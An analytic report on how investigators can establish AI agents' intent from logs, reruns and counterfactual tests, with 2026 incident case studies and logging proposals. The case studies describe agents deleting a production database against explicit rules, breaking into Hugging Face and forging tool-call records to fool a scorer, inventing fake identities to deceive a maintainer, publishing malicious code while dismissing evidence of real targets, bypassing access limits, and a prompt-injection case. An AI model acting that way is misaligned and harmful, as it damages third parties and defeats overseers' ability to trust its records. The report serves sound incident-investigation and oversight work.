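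Restoring an exact copy of the files may not recreate the original situation. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) took snapshots at 24 points in a simulated task, with a fixed script in place of the model and tools that sometimes failed at random. When they restored the snapshots, the continuation differed from the original in 9 of 24 cases at a 5% failure rate and in 20 of 24 at a 20% rate. Yet five copies restored from the same snapshot always agreed. The snapshots had left out the position in the random number sequence, and once the researchers saved it too, every copy matched the original.

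Consistent reruns can all be wrong in the same way. Pakhomov and Nijkamp want anyone who blames a failure on a feature of the agent's history to rerun the agent with that feature changed, and to report how closely a rerun with the history unchanged matches the original.

### A rate and a single act

Suppose the investigator has restored everything and the agent deletes the folder in 80 of 100 reruns. That shows the agent's propensity to delete the folder in that situation, but the court wants to know about one particular deletion. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a review of methods for investigating AI incidents, cites earlier work that treats the randomness of model decisions as a fundamental limit on reconstructing what an agent did.

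The rate also depends on where the rerun starts. Kimi K2.5 cheated at the guessing game in 6 of 99 runs from the beginning. When Aditya and Gerson restarted one of those six after its first paragraph of reasoning, it cheated in 25 of 29 reruns. DeepSeek v4 Pro committed the dashboard cheat in 2 of 77 full runs, and in 53 of 82 reruns that kept its reasoning up to the point where it noted that nothing enforced the check. Both kinds of rate are correct but have different uses. The rate from the beginning bears on what a deployer could have foreseen. The rate from just before the command is closer to the act itself, but the agent may already have made up its mind by then, which leaves less of the act to explain.

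How often an agent repeats an act across reruns doesn't show whether the act was deliberate. An agent might delete backups on purpose in only one run out of 50, while an agent misled by a folder name might delete them by mistake in every run.

Reruns with one feature changed are somewhat more informative. If a clear warning reduces deletions from 80 in 100 to 8 in 100, then at least 90% of the original deletions would not have happened with the warning. A warning would therefore probably have prevented the deletion in question, though this doesn't prove it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that testing a claim about one particular path requires exact replay, with the same random draws in both versions, while testing a claim about rates requires only enough repeats. Companies that use a model hosted by its developer may not be able to replay a run exactly.

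Many motives can fit one act, and changing one feature at a time can miss some of them. Aditya and Gerson gave Kimi K2.5 a fundraising email to improve, along with a document revealing that the company's main client used its product to monitor an ethnic minority in Myanmar. The model disclosed this to investors in 65% of runs. Removing the ethical content reduced the rate to 35%, and removing several concerns together reduced it to about 3%. Moving the story from Myanmar to Sweden made almost no difference while the other concerns were present, but reduced disclosure from 19% to 3% once they were removed. Protecting investors and complying with the law appeared more often than ethics in the model's explanations, although the ethical content had the largest effect.

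*Model Incrimination* therefore relies on independent experiments that point to the same answer. That standard makes sense for an auditor, who wants to know what the agent will do next. For a claim about the past, the experiments narrow down the explanations, but an investigator needs the log to establish which of them applied at the time.

### A rerun for the disk-space case

The investigator would restore the disk and the agent's input to the moment just before it settled on the folder. Restarting after "I'll delete /data/old" would be too late. Each rerun would then use one of four versions of the situation, with these expected results:

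| Version | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | deletes | deletes | deletes |
| A note explains that deleting the folder will ruin the backups | still deletes | still deletes | stops or asks |
| A note of the same length covers something irrelevant | deletes | deletes | deletes |
| The loss has already happened on the disk | leaves the folder alone | still deletes | depends on what was taking up the space |

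The second row separates case C from the other two. The fourth separates A from B, but only once the investigator has ruled out C. If the agent mistook backups in the folder for temporary files, removing those files in advance would free the space, and the mistaken agent would leave the folder alone, just as the agent in case A would.

Both notes should reach the agent the way such information originally did, for example in a file it opens. In an experiment that Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite, moving identical false claims between a model's own thoughts and messages from users, tools or memory changed the rate at which models corrected the claims by 23 to 93 percentage points.

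*Beyond End-to-End Success* offers a way to compare the versions by running each one from the same random starting conditions and counting only the sets of conditions in which the outcomes differ. Suppose that in 12 of 30 matched pairs the agent deletes the folder only when the warning note is absent, and in 2 pairs only when it is present. If the note made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 1.3% of the time. The comparison with the irrelevant note then shows whether any extra note would have had the same effect.

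If the agent stops when it reads the warning, case C becomes more likely but not certain, because a blunt reminder might also deter an agent that already knew the backups depended on the index. To measure how often that happens, the investigator can give the same warning in runs where the agent has already written that the backups depend on the index. If the warning rarely stops the agent in those runs, ignorance is the better explanation for the original deletion.

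If the agent still deletes the folder when told what will happen to the backups, the deployer can no longer argue that it would have behaved well had it known. But an agent can be both ignorant and indifferent, and a person who would have done harm knowingly did not necessarily do it knowingly. The investigator would still need evidence of what the agent knew at the time. The investigator could also pause a separate copy just before the command and ask it what the deletion will do to the backups. If the copy usually can't answer, it is hard to argue that the original agent knew. If it usually can, the original agent could have worked out the answer, although the copy may have done so only because it was asked.

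## What did the logs establish in the agent incidents of 2026?

Real investigations rarely allow the clean restart that the disk-space example assumes. In the largest agent incident of 2026, outside investigators could not rerun the main model because its developer had deactivated it. In another, most of the public evidence comes from the victim. The records of four incidents still show a good deal about why the agents acted, but much less about whether the agents knew they would harm anyone real.

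### PocketOS and the agent's confession

In April 2026 Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses. A single command also wiped the backups, and the outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

*AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) reports that, according to the founder, Jeremy Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it found a mismatch in its credentials. It decided on its own to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. Its instructions prohibited destructive or irreversible commands unless someone explicitly asked for one.

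If that account is right, deleting the volume was a means of fixing the mismatch. Losing the customers' data did not help, because the fix would have worked just as well if the data had survived elsewhere. The loss was a foreseen side effect if the agent knew what the volume held and an accident if it didn't, the same distinction as between cases B and C.

Crane wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent had "confessed in writing". The agent did admit breaking its rules, but its instructions and the command already showed that it had broken them, and the admission doesn't establish what it believed about the volume. What it had read before running the command would be better evidence of that.

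The rule against destructive commands affects how serious the mistake was. A person who was told not to do anything irreversible and then deleted a volume without finding out what was on it would struggle to argue that he had taken reasonable care. If he had noticed that the volume might hold live data, he was probably reckless.

Crane put more of the blame on the surrounding systems, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*. Railway kept the backups on the same volume as the live data and let one call delete both without confirmation. Access tokens with broad permissions let the agent reach production from staging. A negligence claim could rely on those facts without proving what the agent knew. Railway later restored the data, apparently in full, and changed its deletion policy, as Tom's Hardware reported. The recovery reduces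 the damages but doesn't help establish the agent's state of mind.

### Hugging Face and 1,300 transcripts

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the targets can't be broken into through the specified flaw.

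*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the incident for the evaluator METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other, but about 1,200 of them found an unsanctioned way to exchange messages. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face and obtained private database records and repositories.

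OpenAI gave the investigators an unusually full record, with about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' original reasoning rather than summaries, and a copy of the message board with more than 70,000 messages and files. The investigators could trace messages to the agents that wrote them, which let them check the board against the transcripts. After doing this for 100 random messages, they estimated that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

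Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had already worked out how to calculate the flags, but believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag they had not obtained through the specified flaw. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI's first explanation was that the agents wanted to steal solutions to the benchmark, according to the news site The Decoder.

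The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI did not check transcripts in this way, so they could have passed by submitting the flags they had calculated. In their plan, the break-in was still a means to a passing score.

To measure the motives, the investigators had AI agents label the transcripts of 100 attackers that joined during the busiest hour. Each attacker could have several motives. According to the labels, 97 were looking for the scorer's code, information about it or access to it, 89 were looking for solutions or other agents' transcripts, and 21 wanted to help their peers. The main motive was understanding the scorer for about 60% and finding solutions or transcripts for about 30%. OpenAI's first explanation therefore had some basis but was incomplete.

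Some of the agents' behaviour fits the labels. An agent that coordinated much of the cheating hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the test's targets. When the agents it assigned to look found no connection, it seemed to stop pursuing the attack, but its transcript ends soon afterwards and it may have run out of budget.

The break-in was a means to an end whether the agents were trying to get the answers or study the scorer, so a court may not need to decide which motive they had. An engineer trying to prevent the next attack does need to decide, because protecting the answers better would not stop agents that are trying to study the scorer.

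The evidence that agents knew they were exceeding their task is also strong. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. In a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts, the investigators found no agent that concluded the attack was an intended part of the task. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and no agent alerted one.

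A few agents held back. One had a stolen key that would have let it reboot or delete Hugging Face's machines, but it decided not to do either because of the ethical risks. It kept using other stolen credentials. It had therefore recognised and avoided a further harm that was unnecessary to its plan, while continuing with the harm the plan required.

### When the tool calls are forged

A tool call is usually firmer evidence than reasoning text, but some of these agents learned to forge the record of their own tool calls. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of forgery in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. One of these transcripts shows a command that never ran. The command should have printed the word "REAL", but the result recorded after it is "SPOOFTEST".

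The agents tried to deceive a scorer they imagined. The forgeries investigators found were small, obvious tests, and more careful ones might have escaped notice. The agents did not seem to try to alter their written reasoning, where they often discussed the tampering openly. For the steps where they did discuss it, the reasoning text was a better record of what happened than the tool call beside it.

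Another weakness was that the investigators left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, because they had six days on OpenAI's premises and the transcripts often ran to millions of tokens. The same model accounted for about 5% of the attackers, and it often adopted the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about. For example, one attacker had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second reviewing agent suggested that the first had overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the submission.

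The investigators did not notice GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but they weren't confident they would have noticed if it had lied. They couldn't question the research model behind the other 95% of the attackers, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. Their account of the motive therefore depends on what the agents wrote and did, with no reruns to test it.

The investigation also produced evidence about OpenAI. Agents gained administrator access to the company's internal software repository on 26 June. Their activity caused an outage on 4 July, and OpenAI paused several evaluations while it dealt with the flaw. It approved a restart on 7 July, and by the next day agents were again using the repository to exchange messages. This sequence probably matters more to California's claim that the attack was foreseeable than anything the agents wrote about the scorer.

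### Fake identities on GitHub

Later in July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven models on simulated networks. It deliberately gave them internet access and turned off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Two came from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. The other 17 came from Claude Mythos 5, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

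In the most serious run, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

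AISI learned of this because its security team noticed unusual traffic leaving a test system. AISI then searched the transcripts of every run with automated tools and expert readers. The agents had also left traces on GitHub, which gave investigators evidence from outside the test systems. Later agents found and reused accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left there, so a transcript of one run could show an agent following a plan that originated in another.

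AISI concluded that the agent acted as it did to complete its task. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone, but it did so to get the code approved. In several runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that there was no permitted solution. That doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because the agent acted the same way in some runs where it had what it needed to solve the task properly.

AISI could not tell for certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, and described its findings as "a mixed picture". The security company NeuralTrust highlights a passage in AISI's technical report in which the agent reasoned that GitHub was probably "genuinely real" and then continued.

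The fake identities are weaker evidence than they seem that the agent believed it was dealing with a real person. They show that it expected the maintainer to refuse if it was honest, but an agent playing a hacking game could expect the same of a simulated maintainer and invent identities to get past that refusal.

### Believing that the target is real

The agent's belief about whether the maintainer in the GitHub incident was real matters legally in much the same way as knowledge of the folder's contents in the disk-space run. It can matter even more, because the agent needed somebody to accept its code. If it thought the maintainer was real, it intended to deceive a real person, but if it honestly thought the maintainer was part of a simulation, it deceived a real person by accident. The *Model Penal Code* sets a lower threshold for knowledge of existing facts, such as whether a target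 is real. Awareness of a high probability is enough unless the actor believes otherwise.

It is hard to find out what the agent believed. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had attacked real systems during cybersecurity tests. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left that access open. At first the company described these incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept referring to the internet as a simulation. In a longer assessment that September, the company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

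The case that worried the company most also involved Claude Mythos 5. The model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library that most Python software is installed from. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Its reasoning during the incident mostly described the internet as simulated.

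Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each tool result from the run, one at a time and without the surrounding context. The copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. In the original run, the model clearly treated incoming evidence as a sign of the real internet in only 1% of its steps. It could recognise the evidence in isolation but tended to explain it away in context. For example, when security scanners installed the package, the model treated them as scripted characters.

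The company also paused copies at many points and asked whether their actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to the plan, around action 70, up to 88% of the answers acknowledged that possibility. By the time it published the package, around action 1,400, almost none did. Acknowledging a possible effect isn't the same as thinking it highly probable, and the question may have prompted the thought. Even so, a court would face the difficult question of whether an agent that recognised a danger when it made its plan could rely on having reasoned the danger away before it acted.

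One exchange makes recklessness plausible. A copy put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When the questioner asked why it was going ahead, it called that figure "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1–2% or less. A 5% chance of attacking strangers' computers is hard to justify for a test exercise, and a person who lowered his estimate only when asked to explain himself would not be very convincing.

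Other tests suggest that the belief had little influence on the behaviour. When the model was about to commit to the plan, stronger evidence that the internet was real raised the share of copies that wrote that it might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share that went ahead stayed at about 45%. Only an unambiguous notice that the host was on the public internet stopped the model from using its original route. These results are good evidence that the model was willing to risk attacking real systems, but weaker evidence that it knew it was doing so in the original run.

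Anthropic calls the behaviour reckless, meaning a tendency to keep working on a task even when this could lead to harm. Legal recklessness requires awareness of risk. The answers from the paused copies are evidence of that awareness, though they are stronger evidence for the early part of the run than for the later part. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading in its reasoning.

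A model can also be mistaken about whether it has permission. In another of these incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because it had the same name as the fictional target and could be reached from the test network. Adding clues that nobody had authorised the attack made the model much less likely to proceed, so this mistake seems to have contributed to the attack, although the model almost never tried to check whether it had permission.

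This kind of reasoning can mislead whoever reads it. One of Anthropic's newer monitors would have missed the PyPI incident because the model's text led it to treat the environment as simulated. Investigators should therefore record separately what evidence the agent received that the environment was real, what it wrote about that evidence, and whether it tried to check.

### A false tip to the police

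On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, reports that the model's job was to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. The model filled in a form indicating that it might have information about one of the murders.

Anthropic disclosed several cases, including the false tip, on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, Claude ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, reached data that required a token or a fee, or used link-shortening services to get round limits on its browsing tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. It withheld the organisations' names and some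 details, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, so outsiders have to rely largely on the company's reading of its own logs.

The workarounds are fairly easy to classify. An agent that gets past a payment requirement to reach data has used unauthorised access as a means, even if its user's request was innocent. The log would need to show how the agent understood the restriction before anyone could say the agent knew it was doing wrong.

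In Philadelphia, the agent's goal was to submit the form, because that completed the example task. Misleading the police did not serve that goal, since the task would have been just as complete if nobody had read the tip. The agent had no information about the murder, so the tip was clearly false. It is harder to tell whether the agent expected detectives to read it or treated the page as practice material. Wasting their time was a foreseen side effect if the agent expected them to read the tip. Otherwise it was an accident, though a careless one because the page was about real killings.

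CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that the company notified the police on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent the tip. The police said detecting and reporting it had taken two months and called the delay "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The tip had been marked as spam, so it probably did little damage to the investigation. The same delay could have done more damage on a site where detectives acted on every message.

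Incidents are hard to detect even for a company that keeps its transcripts. Anthropic's first search for cybersecurity incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a set that included an attack from January. Its second search covered about 481 million. A company's failure to find incidents in its logs is therefore weak evidence unless the company explains which logs it searched and how.

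### Classifying the acts

The table separates what each agent did from the harm that followed, because the evidence is usually much better for the actions than for the harm. The confidence levels are judgments about the published evidence.

| Incident | Act or harm | Classification | Main evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Deleting the volume | Means of fixing a credential mismatch | The command and the founder's account | Moderate |
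| PocketOS | Losing the live data | Accident, possibly reckless; a foreseen side effect if the agent knew what the volume held | The task concerned staging, and the loss did nothing to help it | Low |
| Hugging Face | Breaking in and taking private data | Means of learning how to fool the scorer | Original reasoning, matched with messages and actions | High |
| AISI | Deceiving a maintainer to get malicious code approved | Means of completing the task | The transcript and the traces on GitHub | High |
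| AISI | Deceiving a real person | Means if the agent thought the maintainer was real, otherwise an accident | Mixed statements in the reasoning | Low |
| Anthropic | Getting past restrictions on data | Means of completing a task | The company's description of its logs | Moderate |
| Anthropic | Submitting the false tip | End, as the agent's own example task | The assignment and the completed form | Moderate |
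| Anthropic | Misleading the police | Foreseen side effect or accident | The tip was plainly false, but what the agent expected is unclear | Low |

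## What must a log record, and who should keep it?

Investigators of the 2026 incidents had to work with whatever records existed. A company that deploys an agent has to decide what to record before anything goes wrong, when nobody knows which details will matter. For the disk-space run, eight kinds of record would be enough to answer most questions about what the agent intended.

| Record | What it would help to settle | Who is best placed to keep it |
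|---|---|---|
| Instructions and permissions | Whether anyone asked for the loss, and what else the agent could have done | Deployer |
| The agent's full input at each step | Whether it had information about the index (case B or C) | Deployer, through the harness |
| Raw reasoning text | Whether it chose the folder because the backups took up space (case A) | Developer, since deployers often get only a summary |
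| Effects the agent predicted | Whether it expected the loss, and how strongly | Deployer |
| Tool calls and results | What it did, and in what order | Deployer and, separately, whoever provides the tool |
| Approvals | What a person saw and accepted | Deployer |
| Model version and settings | Whether a rerun uses the same agent | Developer and deployer |
| Snapshot of the disk | What the folder held, and where a rerun should start | Deployer |

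### What the agent had read

If a company can improve only one of these records, it should probably choose the agent's input, because that best distinguishes case B from case C. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on 23 experts to work out what a report of an attack on an AI agent should contain. It recommends that companies store the full context, meaning everything the model had available to process, because a malicious passage may exist there only briefly and leave no trace. A warning may also leave no trace if the harness drops it when compressing a long session.

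Logging only a file name is not enough, because someone may have edited the file since the agent read it. For memory and outside data, Pustozerova and colleagues would record a version number, or a full copy if there are no versions or the agent can change the contents. In the disk-space run, this would preserve the note about the index as it stood when the agent opened it.

The order of events matters too, and agents often work across machines whose clocks show different times. Suppose the agent opened the note two minutes before the deletion, but the file server's clock was three minutes fast. The server's log would show the reading a minute after the deletion, and case B would look like case C. The harness can avoid this by numbering all its entries in a single sequence.

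### Asking for a prediction

Few logs contain a clear statement of what the agent expected a command to do. Yao would have the agent describe any high-risk action and get a person's confirmation before taking it. A description such as "delete /data/old" would be the same in all three cases, so the agent should also have to state what will be lost and how likely that is. If it answered candidly, it would mention the backups in case B and only temporary files in case C. A stated probability could also help distinguish knowledge from recklessness.

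Like any reasoning text, the agent's answer could leave something out. The question may also prompt the agent to look inside the folder. That is good for the company, but the log will then record more care than the agent would have taken unprompted.

### Actions, approvals and surroundings

Pustozerova and colleagues would record each command and its result, along with whether the agent was using a person's permissions or its own identity. They would also list the tools it used and the others it could have used. An investigator needs to know the unused options to compare the deletion with a harmless alternative.

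Some entries record an action in detail but omit the context needed to interpret it. For example, a click at certain coordinates on a web page means little unless the log also records that the button there was labelled "Approve". A record of a human approval should likewise include what the screen displayed at the time.

A deployer's written policy can also differ from what happened. For example, the policy may require approval for every deletion when a setting has turned off the approval prompts. Pustozerova and colleagues therefore separate the autonomy an agent was designed to have from the autonomy it had during the incident. Yao would treat a user's decision to switch on an autonomous mode as part of the log, because it relaxes that user's control over everything that follows.

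To allow reruns, a log needs at least a transcript of the messages and snapshots of the file system, according to *If we had a misalignment warning shot*. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, add the exact versions of the model and the surrounding system, the random seeds, and the temperature, a setting that controls how much the model's output varies. They would also record the state of outside tools, such as the contents of a shopping cart, before, during and after the agent used them.

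A snapshot taken just before the deletion would have saved the company's backups as well as the evidence, but it would have to be on a different disk. A snapshot on the same disk would keep the deleted data there, so the deletion would free no space and the build would still fail.

### Proposals since the "ethical black box"

In 2017 Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed an "ethical black box" for robots, modelled on aircraft flight data recorders. It would continuously store the robot's sensor data and relevant information about its internal state. For a language model, the equivalent of sensor data is the input, which is easy to store. The internal state is harder to store, and reasoning text is an imperfect substitute for it.

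*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposed activity logs for agents, which would contain "certain inputs and outputs" and help investigators connect an agent's behaviour to particular users' choices. It pointed out that companies may need to keep logs for a long time because some harms appear late. It also noted that combining several agents' logs could show how a malfunction spreads. In the disk-space run, such a log would record the engineer's request and the deletion, but it might not contain the note about the index, depending on which inputs the company kept.

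Ezell and colleagues start from the possible causes of an incident and work back to the records that would test each one. They divide an agent's errors into four types, without assuming that agents think as people do. An agent may fail to notice something, fail to understand it, choose badly between options, or carry out its choice incorrectly. The disk-space agent would fall in case C if it never noticed the note, read the note but didn't grasp what the index did, or meant to delete a different folder. If it understood the note and went ahead, it made a bad choice, which is case B.

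Ezell and colleagues illustrate the need for better records with EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025. An email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal a user's private data. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from public information whether Copilot mistook the hidden instructions for the user's or recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. To find out, investigators would need the email as Copilot received it, the intermediate prompts and the reasoning text.

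Even the more detailed proposals leave gaps. Ezell and colleagues' table of records has no entry for human approvals. Yao's logging duty covers approvals and permissions but doesn't mention reasoning text, although Yao's definition of a complete log includes intermediate reasoning. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that records of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough when people and AI share the work, because many failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. In the disk-space run, the engineer may have assumed that the agent would ask before deleting anything. A log of the agent's actions would not contain that assumption, which bears on the engineer's fault.

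### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act requires logging for "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and safety components of products covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I. A coding agent that clears disk space for an ordinary company probably belongs to neither group, so the logging duties would not apply to it.

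For systems that do qualify, three provisions matter:

- **Article 12:** the system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*.
- **Article 19:** the provider, usually the company that developed the system, must keep those logs for at least six months, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 19*.
- **Article 26(6):** the deployer must also keep them for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*.

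Both retention duties cover only logs under that party's control, and other laws, particularly on data protection, can change the six-month minimum.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. According to its text on EUR-Lex, they now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Even then, a provider can keep selling a type of system without meeting these duties if it was lawfully on the market before the deadline and its design does not change significantly. This exemption may not cover agents for long, because developers often replace the underlying model, which could well count as a significant change.

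The amendment also lets the European Commission limit some duties for AI in products where other EU safety laws give equivalent protection. The Commission can limit duties under Articles 12 and 19, among others, but not Article 26. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify which systems and duties this affects.

Article 12 calls for records of events that help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, monitor the system after sale, and let deployers monitor its operation. It lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification, including when each use started and ended and who verified the results. It does not mention reasoning text. A regulator could argue that nobody can identify an agent's risks without reading its reasoning. A provider could reply that reasoning, unlike a tool call, is not an event.

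The retention duties depend on what the system logs. If an agent automatically records its reasoning, the provider and deployer probably have to keep that text for six months. If they receive only a summary, they don't control the raw text. The company that holds the raw text may have supplied only the model, in which case Article 19 might not apply to that company.

Pustozerova and colleagues add that the Act does not prescribe fields for tool calls, changes to memory or delegation between agents. They also warn that an attack that builds up slowly may go unnoticed for six months. Lost backups could easily go unnoticed too, because a company may not discover that they are unreadable until it has to restore something a year later.

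### Standards still in development

More precise requirements may come from technical standards. Under the Act, a high-risk system that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one the EU has officially published for this purpose, is presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, lists only one such standard for AI, on quality management, with the rest still in development.

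Two of the drafts concern logging: the international standard ISO/IEC 24970 and its European counterpart, prEN 18229-1. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that the international standard had reached its final draft and the European one had reached the enquiry stage. According to the summary in StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, the international draft covers common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events. The summary doesn't mention reasoning text, so the standard may leave that question open as well.

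Engineers already use a more practical set of rules from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for recording what software does. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* sets out common names for the steps in an agent's run, each recorded as a "span". The common names make it easier to combine records from different companies' software. A guide from the database company Greptime (2026) reported in May that the conventions were still in development, with no public date for a stable version.

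The conventions would do little on their own to separate the three cases. The software vendor TrueFoundry says the spans don't expose a model's private reasoning and appear only if the agent's software produces them. According to learn-traeai's online tutorial *OpenTelemetry GenAI Semantic Conventions*, software that follows the conventions should leave out inputs and outputs unless someone switches them on. With those defaults, the log of the disk-space run might show that the agent used the shell at 14:04 but not what it had read beforehand.

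### A hash chain in three entries

A complete log is of little use if somebody can rewrite it after the loss. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. It relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a short code, or fingerprint. Changing one character of the text changes the fingerprint, and with a good hash function nobody can feasibly find a second text with the same fingerprint.

Each entry's fingerprint covers the entry's text and the previous entry's fingerprint. The example uses invented four-character fingerprints, though real ones are much longer.

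| Entry | Text | What goes into the hash | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02 opened the note about the index | The text of entry 1 | 7c1e |
| 2 | 14:04 ran `rm -rf /data/old` | 7c1e and the text of entry 2 | b305 |
| 3 | 14:05 build passed | b305 and the text of entry 3 | 29fa |

Suppose the deployer wants to argue for case C and changes entry 1 to "14:02 checked the folder's size". The fingerprint of entry 1 is no longer 7c1e, so entry 2 no longer produces b305, and the chain no longer ends in 29fa. Anyone who repeats the calculation will see that the log has changed.

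A deployer who controls the whole log could recalculate all three fingerprints and produce a new chain with no visible fault. To guard against this, the harness should regularly send the latest fingerprint to an outsider with no interest in changing the log, such as a timestamping service. If the outsider received 29fa on the day of the run, a chain that now ends in anything else is not the original. The outsider doesn't need to see the log, and a long fingerprint reveals almost nothing about the log's contents.

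The chain cannot prove that an entry was true when the harness wrote it. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face forged the results of their own commands, and a hash chain would have preserved those forgeries. If the disk-space agent wrote "this folder contains only temporary files", the chain would show that the sentence existed before the outsider received the fingerprint. This rules out someone writing it after the client complained, but the agent may still have known it was false. The chain also cannot reveal events that the harness never recorded.

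The company deploying the agent needs to keep it away from the logging system. The harness can send each entry to a separate machine where the agent has no write permission. Pustozerova and colleagues cite researchers who recommend treating the model as an untrusted component and enforcing security in the surrounding system. They also warn that an attacker who knows what a company records can design an attack that leaves nothing in those records. Logs from outside parties, such as a cloud provider's record of deletions, are harder for the agent to alter, and investigators can compare them with the company's own.

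### Privacy and cost

An agent's input can contain employees' emails, customers' details and passwords. Storing all of it is hard to reconcile with data minimisation, the principle in European privacy law that organisations should hold only the personal data they need. Ezell et al. and Pustozerova et al. both respond by separating what a company keeps from what it discloses. A published incident report could contain redacted extracts, while investigators would see more on request. This protects people from publicity, but the stored log remains attractive to thieves. Pustozerova et al. also point out that an attacker might cause an incident to force confidential information into the report.

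A company can reduce the risk by storing the sensitive text separately, under tighter access controls, and putting only a reference and a hash of the text in the main log. If the company builds the hash chain from these hashes, it can later erase a person's data without breaking the chain. It should add a random value to each text before hashing it, because outsiders could otherwise guess short texts and check them against the hashes.

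Some customers prefer that the developer keep nothing. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a policy violation. Both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements under which they stored no data by default. Ezell and colleagues suggest restricting who qualifies for such agreements and keeping logs longer where agents handle money or other risky tasks. If the developer keeps no copy, there may be no record of the raw reasoning by the time a restore fails.

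Text takes up fairly little space if the harness saves each piece only once. Suppose a session has 300 rounds and the agent's input grows steadily to 200,000 tokens. Saving the whole input at every round would take about 30 million tokens, or 120 megabytes at four characters per token. Saving only what is new each round, with a note of anything the harness removed, would take about 0.8 megabytes. A company that runs 10,000 such sessions a day would store about 1.2 terabytes a day with the first method and 8 gigabytes with the second.

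Disk snapshots cost much more, so a company might take them only before commands it can't undo. The harness must then recognise such commands, which is difficult because a harmless-looking script can delete files. Pustozerova and colleagues treat efficient, tamper-resistant storage as an unsolved research problem.

### Reasoning that only the developer can read

Developers have a commercial reason to withhold raw reasoning, because rivals could use it to train competing models. They could instead offer to answer questions about it, such as whether it mentions backups. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* explains that even correct answers would not be enough, because investigators read the reasoning to find out which questions to ask. For example, an investigator who had never heard of the index would not ask whether the agent had considered it.

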